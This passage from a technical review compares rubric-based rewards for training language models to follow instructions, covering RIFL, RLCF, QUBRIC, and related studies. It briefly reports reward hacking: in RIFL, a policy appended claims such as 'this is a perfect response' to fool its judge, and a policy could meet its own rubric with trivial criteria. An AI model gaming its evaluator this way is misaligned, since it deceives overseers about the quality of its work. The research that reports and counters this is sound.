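| Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the reward based on a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. The table better supports the narrower conclusion that model-written rubrics were most useful when the model could draw on an expert's answer. This fits the RubricBench results, where models given only the prompt missed many of the criteria that people considered important.

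The weights seem to matter little. Models trained with all the criteria and their categories scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the category labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. What appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

### RIFL: the rubric writer and the judge

Gunjal and colleagues used existing models to write and apply their rubrics. For RIFL (rubric-based instruction-following learning), He and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to write rubrics, another to judge replies, and a third as the policy.

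According to the published version of the paper, the first copy learned from roughly 20,000 to 30,000 rubrics that experts had written for a separate set of prompts. To test it, the researchers had a language model match the copy's criteria with those of experts on new prompts. The F1 score rose from 0.639 to 0.790. The copy then wrote rubrics for the roughly 10,000 human-written prompts that the policy trained on.

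A score of 0.790 still leaves a fair number of differences. If a rubric omits something the user asked for, the policy gets no reward for doing it. If a rubric adds a requirement the user never made, an all-or-nothing reward is harsher, because a reply that does exactly what the user wanted earns nothing.

The second copy, the judge, learned in two stages from experts who had marked replies criterion by criterion and given their reasons. It first imitated these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. It then marked replies to about 14,000 prompts by itself and received a reward equal to the share of criteria on which it agreed with the expert. A program computed this reward by comparing the judge's yes-or-no answers with the expert's.

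He et al. published two kinds of results for the judge. The first column below gives a strict F1 score, which counts a prompt as right only if the judge gets every criterion right.

| Judge | Whole prompts (F1) | Accuracy on single criteria | Missed criteria (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 | 84.6% | 0.506 |
| After imitating experts | 0.656 | 83.6% | 0.535 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 | 84.8% | 0.591 |
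| o3-mini | 0.706 | 86.4% | 0.633 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.740 | 87.6% | 0.685 |

The preprint gave o3-mini 0.723 on whole prompts. By either figure, the trained judge is about as good as o3-mini at that level.

Training hardly changed the judge's accuracy on single criteria, but it made the judge better at detecting when a reply missed one. Failing to detect this was the main weakness of the judges in IF-RewardBench. The improvement matters a great deal for RIFL because its reward is all-or-nothing, so a reply whose only fault goes undetected gets the same reward as a perfect one.

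### Self-praise and endless rewriting

In early experiments, the policy learned to add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its replies, which sometimes misled the judge. He et al. therefore added two criteria to every rubric: the reply must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

Without the two criteria, the policy in one of their examples answered a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class by explaining after each joke which requirements it met. It then revised one joke and repeated the whole list until the reply broke off.

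In another example, a parent wants an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. After training with the original Maverick as judge, the policy wrote an invitation, tried to count the exclamation marks, and kept rewriting the text without finishing. After training with the improved judge, it wrote the invitation once, but with ten exclamation marks.

He et al. say that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They give examples but no counts, and they leave it to later work to measure how often the judge wrongly passed replies as training went on. Such criteria also work only against tricks developers have already noticed.

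### What RIFL improved

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| – single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| – carried context | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| – system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Arena Hard v0.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Arena Hard v2.0 | 30.9 | 31.7 |

The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF is too large to be due to chance in the selection of benchmark prompts. It is also unlikely to come only from exploiting the training judge, because a different judge, o3-mini, graded the final replies. This remains possible, however, because judges often share mistakes. The results also come from one training run of one model, and a second run might give a somewhat different gain.

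AdvancedIF is the test closest to the training data. Surge AI's experts wrote the prompts for both, and the rubric writer was trained on rubrics from Surge AI. The gain on AdvancedIF therefore shows mainly that the policy improved on new prompts similar to those in its training data.

Other researchers wrote MultiChallenge, so it is a better test of transfer, but it has only 273 conversations. A rise of 2.9 points means about eight more successes, and a score near 40% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The model had limited room to improve on IFEval, and its score there did not meaningfully change.

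Arena Hard compares a model's replies to open-ended requests with those of a fixed opponent and reports the percentage of wins. The policy's scores did not fall on either version, whereas the Tülu model lost a third of its AlpacaEval 2 score when Pyatkin and colleagues trained it on program checks alone. The starting models and the tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it if a judge that evaluates meaning is harder to satisfy with bolded keywords.

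### Which reward worked best

He and colleagues also trained Maverick with a fractional reward and with the hybrid reward. The table gives prompt-level scores on AdvancedIF:

| Reward | Single requests | Carried context | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

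The hybrid row contains an error. It lists an average of 55.7, which is the highest of its three scores, but the scores average 52.8. The version published at ACL in July 2026 has the same figures. The all-or-nothing reward comes first either way, but the hybrid's rank depends on which figure is wrong. If the category scores are right, the hybrid reward did slightly worse than the fractional one. If the average is right, the score for single requests should be 64.3, and the hybrid comes second, as the paper reports.

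The fractional row is strange in a different way. Training with this reward apparently lowered the single-request score by 11 points, from 60.7 before training, and raised the carried-context score by 13. In all the paper's other AdvancedIF results, models do better on single requests than on carried context, so someone may have swapped the two numbers, which would leave the average unchanged. The all-or-nothing reward leads by 4.5 points when the three categories count equally. If the row is correct as printed, that lead shrinks to 2 points when every dialogue counts equally, because carried context is the largest category.

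He and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that the all-or-nothing reward matches the benchmark, which also gives credit only for perfect replies. This is convincing, and it implies that the fractional reward might do better on a benchmark that scores each criterion. The second is that the judge's mistakes add more noise to the fractional reward. That is true for poor replies, where one wrong verdict changes the fractional reward but leaves the all-or-nothing reward at zero. The opposite is true for perfect replies, where one wrong verdict lowers the fractional reward by a seventh but reduces the all-or-nothing reward to zero.

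*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and elsewhere, repeats the comparison with three smaller policies. Each cell gives the score after training with the fractional reward, then with the all-or-nothing reward:

| Policy | AdvancedIF, prompt level | AdvancedIF, criterion level | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 / 47.3 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 84.3 / 83.0 | 32.3 / 33.0 |
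| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 / 32.1 | 72.0 / 72.3 | 78.6 / 79.7 | 28.2 / 32.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 / 35.3 | 73.5 / 73.5 | 68.2 / 76.2 | 23.8 / 24.2 |

On AdvancedIF, the two rewards lead to scores within about a point of each other, and neither is better for all three policies. The criterion-level scores are almost the same, so the fractional reward does not seem to have an advantage even on the score it resembles. The largest gap is on IFEval, where Llama 3.2 3B scored eight points higher with the all-or-nothing reward. With the fractional reward, its training became unstable and it ended below the 70.6% it had scored before training.

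Together, the two studies slightly favor the all-or-nothing reward, but they don't confirm a lead as large as RIFL's. They also suggest that a model can learn from this reward even when most of its replies miss at least one criterion, since Qwen2.5-7B did so after passing only 29% of AdvancedIF prompts before training. For rubrics of 20 or more criteria, the fractional reward would probably be safer, because many models pass fewer than one in 20 of those prompts.

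### Rewards for individual tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* is mainly about a third option. If a reply to the hikes request gets everything right except the italics, it would make sense to discourage the header and leave the rest of the reply alone. The researchers trained a small model to predict, from 0 to 1, how relevant each token is to each criterion. This model learned from examples that a language model had labelled, many of which were good replies rewritten to break one constraint.

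During training, a token relevant to a criterion gets a positive reward if the reply meets that criterion and a negative one if it does not. The method standardises these token rewards within each reply, averages them over the criteria, and adds half the result to the reply's ordinary GRPO advantage. The relevance model increased the amount of computation by 8.5%.

Adding token rewards to the all-or-nothing reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 79.7% to 82.3%. The method should help least when a reply leaves something out, because no token in the reply is the source of the error. In one of the paper's examples, the relevance model gives low scores to the entire text of a reply that begins with "Answer:" instead of the required "My Answer:".

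### Using the rubric in other ways

The methods so far use the rubric only after the policy has replied. In Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, the policy writes a rubric of its own first and then an answer that should satisfy it. The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.3 × score on the dataset's rubric + 0.5 × score on the policy's own rubric + 0.2 × format score

A policy could cheat on the second part by writing one trivial criterion and meeting it. To discourage this, the format score depends on the number of criteria in the rubric, peaking at 10 and falling to zero at 5 and 15.

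After this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.9 on IFEval, IFBench and InFoBench. The same model averaged 54.0 when it reasoned freely before answering and was rewarded only according to the dataset's rubric. The version that writes rubrics was already 1.3 points ahead after the initial stage, in which both versions learned their format by imitating Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the reward explains only part of the difference.

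The policy did just as well when the dataset's rubric was left out of the reward, averaging 57.2, compared with 56.8 when only the dataset's rubric counted. Yu and colleagues attribute this to consistency between the model's rubrics and its replies. Before reinforcement learning, the model often wrote down a requirement correctly and then failed to follow it. However, the rubrics from the policy trained only on its own criteria were worse than the others for judging replies to new prompts. Writing a rubric seems to have helped that policy meet the requirements it listed, even though it did not become better at identifying what a good reply needs.

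Other methods change how the verdicts are used in training. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the criteria for science questions by the skill they test and gives extra credit for progress on the weakest. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF) uses rubric scores to choose the better and worse replies for preference training. Rubric-guided self-distillation gives the rubric to one copy of the policy, which then teaches a copy without it.

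## Before-and-after tests on other instruction-following benchmarks

The main RIFL results compare Llama 4 Maverick before and after training, and several other studies share this design. Researchers train a model on one set of instructions, then compare its scores before and after on a benchmark with different prompts and often a different format. Most surprisingly, Surge AI found that training a model on single requests improved its behaviour in long conversations.

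### Training on ComplexConstraints

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on about 900 of their single-turn prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Their reward formula allows for three kinds of criteria:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

All the criteria in this experiment were of the required kind, so the reward was the ordinary fractional one. An all-or-nothing reward would have taught the model very little. Before training, the model met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts. If its misses were independent, it would have met all 19 criteria of a typical prompt about three times in 100,000 attempts. If the misses tended to occur together, that figure would be higher, but probably not by enough to matter.

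The first row of the table gives a criterion-level score, and the others give prompt-level scores, all in percent:

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts | 57.9 | 73.4 | 15.5 |
| AdvancedIF | 28.2 | 36.6 | 8.4 |
| – single requests | 34.1 | 40.1 | 6.0 |
| – carried context | 28.8 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
| – system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 | 12.4 |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1 | 51.2 | 10.1 |
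| – retaining instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 | 22.1 |
| – staying consistent | 33.5 | 44.0 | 10.5 |
| – using details from earlier turns | 59.5 | 65.3 | 5.8 |

On the held-out prompts, the trained model almost matched Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which is about 60 times as large and scored 73.9%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that 1,000 expert-written examples closed the gap on this capability. But only the smaller model had been trained on prompts by these experts and on this judge's verdicts. Surge AI itself calls the results on the two outside benchmarks more informative.

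The researchers did not use AdvancedIF or MultiChallenge to tune the training or choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and GPT-5-mini did not grade the AdvancedIF replies. The margin of error is about three points for the gain on AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 dialogues, and at most about eight for the gain on MultiChallenge, which has 273 conversations. Neither gain is therefore likely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts. MultiChallenge has a fourth category, which the paper does not report separately. If all four categories count equally, the score in that category rose by only about two points.

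Surge AI also describes how individual replies changed. In the conversation with a three-sentence limit, the untrained model used five sentences to answer the question about photographing the Milky Way, and the trained model used three. When the user mistakenly placed Olympus Mons on Venus, the untrained model elaborated on the "Venus connection", while the trained model designed the weapon and corrected the mistake. In a single-request task about restaurant scheduling, the untrained model wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. After training, it produced a complete schedule and marked only the shifts that nobody could fill.

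In the MultiChallenge examples, the untrained model failed all four attempts and the trained model passed all four. These examples illustrate the change clearly, but they do not show how common it was.

### How far to trust the gains

The experiment used one training run. Mehta and colleagues say they have not measured how much the results vary between runs, and the general size of each gain is more reliable than the exact figure. The margins above account only for the choice of test prompts, so the results of a second run could differ by more than these margins.

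All four authors work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data and would benefit if a small amount of it improved models broadly. Surge's experts also wrote AdvancedIF for He and colleagues, so the gain on that benchmark could partly reflect how the company tends to write prompts and criteria. MultiChallenge comes from another group, so its 10-point gain is better evidence of transfer, even though it has fewer conversations.

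Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI compare their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with RIFL's 6.7 points, and note that AdvancedIF resembles RIFL's training data but not theirs. But Surge worked on both ComplexConstraints and AdvancedIF, which should count against its own result for the same reason. Surge also says it needed only 1,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 and 14,000 prompts for RIFL. RIFL used those prompts to train its judge, whereas Surge used GPT-5-mini as the judge. RIFL's policy still trained on far more prompts than Surge's, roughly 10,000, but it was also a much larger model that started from 51%. The paper calls the comparison suggestive, which seems right.

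### One skill or several?

Mehta and colleagues suggest that practice on single requests helps a model remember an instruction from eight turns ago because keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one prompt or build up over a conversation. System prompts fit this idea well, since they are also lists of requirements that apply together. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis and leave a controlled test to later work.

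Some evidence from other models supports it. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns and did not detect worse performance in longer conversations. The models met constraints from the opening message as often as constraints from the last one. If models don't fail because they forget constraints, a model that gets better at meeting them in single prompts should also improve in conversations. However, the tasks in this analysis had at most three constraints, all about format, and the researchers cite another benchmark on which accuracy falls over 50 turns.

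The pattern of gains in the Surge experiment fits the hypothesis less well. AdvancedIF's single requests resemble the training prompts most closely, yet the model improved least on them. The long rubrics for system prompts do not fully explain this, because the estimated share of individual criteria met also rose least on single requests, by about two points, compared with three on carried context and four on system prompts. These estimates assume that misses are independent and that every rubric has the average length for its category. The largest gain of all was on retaining instructions, where a model may have only one early instruction to remember, such as the three-sentence limit.

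Perhaps the model instead became better at acting on details it had already noticed. In another of Surge AI's examples, a user mentions that they love sending flowers and later needs a gift idea. The untrained model recalled the flowers in its reasoning but left them out of its answer, whereas the trained model suggested a bouquet. Yu and colleagues saw a similar failure in *Think-with-Rubrics*, where a model often wrote down a requirement correctly and then did not follow it.

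Studies that train models on conversations suggest that single-turn and multi-turn ability are at least partly separate. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that training on artificial conversations narrowed the gap between the two, raising a multi-turn score by up to 12.8 points with fine-tuning and 9.2 with preference training. Preference training hardly changed single-turn scores.

The reverse can also fail. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), Qwen3-4B was trained to call software tools on either single-turn or multi-turn examples. Single-turn training left its multi-turn score roughly unchanged, at 20.2%. Multi-turn training lowered the score to 15.9%, which the paper attributes to the quality of the examples and a poor match with the benchmark. Each result comes from one run, and calling tools is a different task from following a user's style rules,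 but the experiment includes the matched comparison that the Surge study lacks.

A direct test could borrow a method from *Found in Conversation* (2026), which compares conversations with single prompts that contain exactly the same information. Any difference in score must then come from how the information arrives. The paper defines a recovery rate, the fraction of this gap that training closes:

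R = (M′ − M) / (S − M)

S is the original model's score on the single prompts, M is its score on the conversations, and M′ is the trained model's score on the conversations. If S is 60%, M is 40% and M′ is 55%, then R is 75%. To test Mehta and colleagues' hypothesis, researchers would also need the trained model's score on the single prompts. If that had risen from 60% to 75%, the model would have improved by 15 points in both formats, and the 20-point gap would remain. This would suggest that training had improved a shared skill but had not reduced some further difficulty that conversations pose.

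Researchers could also train one copy of a model on prompts with about 19 criteria and another on the same tasks with two or three. If the transfer comes from learning to keep track of many requirements, the first copy should improve more on conversations.

### Training on AdvancedIF and testing on IFEval

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a smaller experiment to demonstrate Autorubric, their software for grading with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 of AdvancedIF's 402 single requests and used the other 81 as a validation set to check progress during training. The reward was the average rubric score from Gemini 3 Flash.

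The training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. On the 81 validation prompts, the model scored 0.756 before training and 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. A later checkpoint scored 0.629, so keeping the final model would have meant keeping one that was worse at the task it was trained on than before training.

Choosing the best of ten checkpoints tends to exaggerate the gain, because the top score is usually partly luck. Rao and Callison-Burch chose their checkpoint and measured its improvement on the same 81 prompts, and they warn that the p-value of 0.032 doesn't account for this. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect.) They also generated new replies from both versions of the model and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023,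 with a p-value of 0.243. The number of perfect replies rose from 25 to 26, compared with a rise from 21 to 30 under the original judge.

Transfer to IFEval was also uncertain. The trained model did at least as well as the original on eight of nine groups of instructions, and its largest gain was 4.5 points, on punctuation. But the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). An experiment with 321 training prompts could easily miss a small effect, so there may still have been some transfer.

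It does not contradict the Surge result either. Mehta and colleagues had almost three times as many prompts, with more criteria per prompt, and their model had more room to improve. They also tested on benchmarks that depend more on meaning and context than IFEval does. Surge AI says the model improved on every evaluation it ran, but IFEval was not among them.

Learning to satisfy a judge could even make a model less careful about exact rules. *QUBRIC* (2026), which rewrites training prompts and their rubrics together, raised the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0 to 76.5 and also improved the criterion-level score on AdvancedIF. The IFEval score fell 1.7 points, which the paper describes as a trade-off between strict formatting and answer quality. A drop that small could be chance, but neither it nor RIFL's flat IFEval score suggests that rubric training routinely improves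 exact formatting.

### A reward without an outside judge

In the experiments by Surge and by Rao and Callison-Burch, a separate commercial model judged the replies. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, instead used program checks and a small classifier that only estimates whether a reply meets a constraint.

The classifier needs examples of constraints met and missed, and the researchers found a way to produce them without labelling any replies. They add constraints to an instruction one at a time and have a model reply at each step. For the hikes request, the steps might be:

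1. Recommend some hikes in the Ozarks.
2. Recommend some hikes in the Ozarks, for a ten-year-old reader.
3. Recommend some hikes in the Ozarks, for a ten-year-old reader, in the style of a pirate.

The reply to step 2 becomes an example that meets the constraint on the reader's age, and the reply to step 1 becomes one that misses it. The replies to steps 3 and 2 likewise form a pair for the pirate style. These labels can be wrong, for instance if the first reply already suits a child. But when three annotators ranked the replies to 50 instructions, their rankings agreed closely with the assumed order (Kendall's correlation of 0.94). A classifier trained on these labels was 85.3% accurate, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human labels.

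During training, a program scores each constraint that code can check as 1 or 0, and the classifier gives a probability for each of the others. The reward is the average of these scores. An outside judge such as GPT-5-mini can use its own knowledge when applying a rubric and assess things the prompt never states, whereas this classifier has only learned to recognise stated constraints. But it is much faster. In a test with five constraints, it took 0.3 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for QwQ-32B, a large reasoning model used as a judge.

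The method that Ren and colleagues call self-supervised still relies partly on other models. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, and some policies were trained with a classifier built on a different model.

The paper highlights results for one eight-billion-parameter model, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Its score on AgentIF, a benchmark of long instructions for AI agents, rose from 57.4% to 63.5%, and its MultiChallenge score rose from 21.4% to 28.7%. These gains of 6.1 and 7.3 points are among the largest in the study. Across all eight models, the median gain was a little over two points on AgentIF and under three on MultiChallenge. One model got slightly worse on AgentIF, and another gained only 0.4 points on MultiChallenge, equivalent to about one conversation.

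All eight models improved on MultiChallenge, though the smaller gains would mean little individually. One lucky training run is unlikely to explain improvement across all eight, but it could explain the result for Surge's single model. The eight results are not fully independent, because the models were trained on the same instructions and tested on the same conversations.

Ren and colleagues attribute the improvement to a closer match between a model's reasoning and its final answer. In one example, the model was asked for a poem about a curious cat, with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Before training, the model mentioned all three rules in its reasoning but then wrote 15 sentences with commas and no title. After training, it followed all three. GPT-4.1 also rated the models' reasoning and answers as more consistent after training. These results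 fit Surge's flower example better than they fit the idea that the model had learned to track more requirements, but they don't show that consistency caused the gains.

### Training on conversations directly

A developer can improve a model's conversations by training it on conversations. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Amazon in eight stages, one of them for instruction following. That stage used 14,000 single requests with constraints that code can check, and 13,000 conversations in which a model playing the user had tried to make the assistant fail. The reward was all-or-nothing, with code checking what it could and a judge model deciding the rest.

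| Test | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |

The gain of 24.7 points on MultiChallenge is more than twice that of Surge's model, but the Amazon team trained a much larger model on about 30 times as many prompts. The team's training conversations also required skills that MultiChallenge tests, such as retaining instructions across turns and staying consistent. The result therefore shows that the training transfers to new conversations written by other people, but it does not show whether training on single requests transfers to conversations.

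IFEval scores improved here and, for all eight models, in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. Both teams' training data included constraints that code can check. Scores did not clearly improve in the RIFL, *QUBRIC* or Autorubric experiments, where a judge model supplied the reward. The models and starting scores differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a developer who needs exact formatting would be wise to train on formatting constraints directly.

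Chang and colleagues also tried adding about ten criteria per prompt for desirable but optional content. The policy began to write long, repetitive replies that covered as many of these criteria as possible. With only necessary criteria, its final replies became shorter during training, partly because unnecessary text can break a constraint.

### What else could explain the gains

A before-and-after comparison can show that a model improved on a test, provided the test has enough prompts and the researchers repeat the training, but not which part of the training caused the improvement. The Surge experiment had no comparison group trained on the same 900 prompts with a simple quality score, so it can't show whether the experts' criteria made the difference.

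Almost any further reinforcement learning might also raise scores. After the instruction-following stage, the Amazon model went through four more stages, three for using tools, writing code and searching the web, and one for general quality. Its final MultiChallenge score was 65.8%, ten points higher than after the instruction-following stage. The two scores appear in different sets of results, so a change in the test set-up could explain some of the difference. Still, the gain was as large as that of Surge's model, even though the later stages had other aims. The tool-use stage alone raised the IFEval score from 94.7% to 96.2%.

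Rubric training might also raise scores on many benchmarks by leading a model to reason more before it answers. When Xu and colleagues switched on reasoning for Qwen3.5 9B, the share of its replies that met every constraint rose from 16.0% to 28.0% without any training. Such a benefit would be real, but training with a reward for correct answers in mathematics might produce it too.

Shorter replies could have a similar effect. At the checkpoint Rao and Callison-Burch selected, replies to the validation prompts were a third shorter than before training. A shorter reply is less likely to exceed a word limit or include something the user has forbidden, so a simple length penalty might have produced part of the gain.

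To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same prompts with different rewards, and repeat each run several times. For a small model, the judging need not cost much. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for all the verdicts in their training run.

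## Controlled comparisons of rubric rewards with other rewards

Several teams have trained copies of one model with different rewards, a comparison missing from the before-and-after studies. Rubrics did better in the best-known comparison, from 2025, but a 2026 study found that training with rubrics for ordinary user requests can fail to improve a model.

### RLCF: rubrics from real requests

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, took 130,000 real requests from WildChat and had language models write a rubric for each one:

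1. Four small models of different sizes answer the request, so that the answers vary in quality.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the answers and lists the ways a reply could fail. Each becomes a criterion with a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers add one criterion to every rubric: the reply must address the request directly, stay on topic and suit the context. In early experiments, the policy had sometimes written an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

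The 72-billion-parameter model also acts as the judge. It scores the reply on each criterion from 0 to 100, repeating this 25 times to get a steadier average. If it is highly confident that code can check a criterion exactly, it also writes a program that gives the reply 0 or 100. The criterion's score is then the average of the program's score and the judge's. The reply's overall score is the weighted average of its criterion scores.

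One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, and one reply was a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese. The program gave the jumble 100 and the judge gave it 0, so its final score was well below that of a correct translation. Without a rubric, the same judge gave both replies an overall score of 100.

RLCF (reinforcement learning from checklist feedback) has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two replies to each request. It keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion, and trains the model with DPO to prefer the reply with the higher score. Despite the name, the model learns from these fixed pairs, whereas GRPO would reward each new reply it writes during training.

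### RLCF against preference reward models

Other copies of the policy were trained on pairs ranked by one of four other scorers. Two were preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The other two used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without rubrics, either to rate four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, or to give one overall score.

| What ranked the replies | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
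|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The IFEval and FollowBench scores are prompt-level (strict for IFEval), and the InFoBench scores are criterion-level. The last two columns are win rates, adjusted for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval. The paper's FollowBench score of 72.6 for the judge with four fixed qualities is doubtful, because the scores for the five levels average 70.1 and three of them are identical to those in the row below.

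RLCF is the only method that did not lower any of these scores. It clearly beat the preference reward models on FollowBench and IFEval, where both of them made the policy worse. On InFoBench it was about level with ArmoRM, and Skywork did better than RLCF on both tests of general quality. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because in this experiment rubrics were better than reward models only for teaching a policy to meet constraints. Even on IFEval, which tests this, RLCF raised the strict score by only about one prompt in 541, though the loose score rose from 75.0% to 77.3%.

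The reward models differ from RLCF in more than the rubric. They are smaller than the 72-billion-parameter judge, and other teams trained them on other data. The runs that used them also kept the pairs with the largest difference in overall score, whereas RLCF kept pairs with a large difference on a single criterion. The judge that gave one overall score is a fairer comparison, because it is the same model with almost the same prompt. The policy scored 70.3 on FollowBench when trained with this judge without rubrics, and 73.8 when the judge used rubrics but no programs. Most of RLCF's lead over the policy trained on overall scores therefore seems to come from the rubric, and the programs added another 1.5 points.

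How the rubric was written also mattered. When a model wrote the criteria from the request without reading any answers, the policy did just as well on InFoBench, but its strict IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 69.5%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that such criteria mostly repeat the request, which a policy already trained to follow instructions understands.

RLCF did less well with a model that had no instruction training. The model met every constraint on 51.7% of FollowBench prompts after RLCF, compared with 55.8% after imitating WildChat conversations.

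On RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM are better than RLCF's rubric scores at predicting which of two replies people prefer. On the ordinary chat questions, ArmoRM was right 96.9% of the time and the rubric scores 90.0%. A scorer that is worse at predicting preferences can apparently still be better for training models to follow constraints, perhaps because people often prefer a reply for reasons that have little to do with the constraints.

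The method requires a lot of computation. Scoring the replies took about four days on eight H100 processors, although using five scores per criterion instead of 25 would have cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit. A specialised judge may require even less computation. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained one to check lists of constraints. They report substantial gains for policies, with less computation than when strong general models are the judges.

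### Later tests of RLCF

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, retested the published RLCF model on InFoBench. They measured 81.5 instead of 84.1, but their score for the starting model was also lower, at 76.0 instead of 78.1. The gain was 5.5 points, close to the original 6.0. This is good evidence that the measured gain is reproducible, particularly as the team was promoting a rival method, but it doesn't show that a second training run would give the same result. They did not retest ArmoRM, so its 83.5 isn't comparable with the new RLCF score.

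Rubric-ARM trains one model to write rubrics and another to compare two replies with them. Both learn from data on which reply people or models preferred. In the Rubric-ARM paper, a GRPO experiment compares the method with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before giving its verdict, using the same starting policy. Training with Rubric-ARM raised the policy's strict IFEval score from 72.5% to 76.2%, while training with RM-R1 raised it to 73.6%. On IFBench, the score rose from 28.2% to 34.8% with Rubric-ARM and to 30.6% with RM-R1. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM also did slightly better on AlpacaEval.

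*C2* (2026) trained an ordinary reward model and a rubric-based one on the same preference data, which removes one of the differences in the RLCF experiment. For the weaker of two starting policies, training with the ordinary model raised three win rates by 6 to 8 points, compared with 11 to 14 for the rubric-based model. For the stronger policy, the gains were 1 to 2 points and 3 to 5 points, respectively. Win rates measure general quality, where RLCF had trailed Skywork, so these results are evidence for rubrics in that area.

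### Why vague questions yield vague criteria

Viswanathan and colleagues used people's requests unchanged. *QUBRIC*, by researchers at Amazon and Georgia Tech, argues that many such requests are too open-ended for anyone to write a good rubric. For example, one user asked, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading." A good answer might be about data, costs, risk or software. A rubric writer must either require details specific to one answer, which is unfair to the others, or use a vague criterion such as "the explanation is accurate".

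Like Mehta and colleagues, the researchers prefer criteria that contain the necessary facts. For a question about why ice takes up more space than water, "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate, while "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" only requires the judge to look for that statement. Four judges agreed more closely with a reference judge on criteria that contain the facts (average kappa 0.72) than on criteria that don't (0.61), although the sample had only 59 of the latter.

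Asking a model to narrow a question can make the question worse for training. Another user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model given no further guidance narrowed this to the exact upper limit in a 2018 guideline, which the policy could not look up. All four of the policy's sampled replies failed all six criteria, so they would have given GRPO no training signal. In two similar cases, the model invented a document, and the rubric then rewarded the policy for saying it had no access to it.

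QUBRIC's way of rewriting has five steps, shown here for the question about trading:

1. Four larger models answer the original question, and a model extracts key points from their answers. One is look-ahead bias, the mistake of letting a trading program learn from data that would not have existed yet.
2. A model chooses one or two key points and builds a scenario around them. A trader's program is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading, and it processed all the data before dividing it into training and test sets. What is the most likely flaw, and how should the trader fix it?
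3. A further check discards questions that give away their answer or contradict themselves.
4. A model compares a strong answer with one from the policy and writes criteria, especially for what the policy's answer lacks. Here the reply must name look-ahead bias and explain how future information leaked into the training data.
5. The researchers keep only questions on which the starting policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

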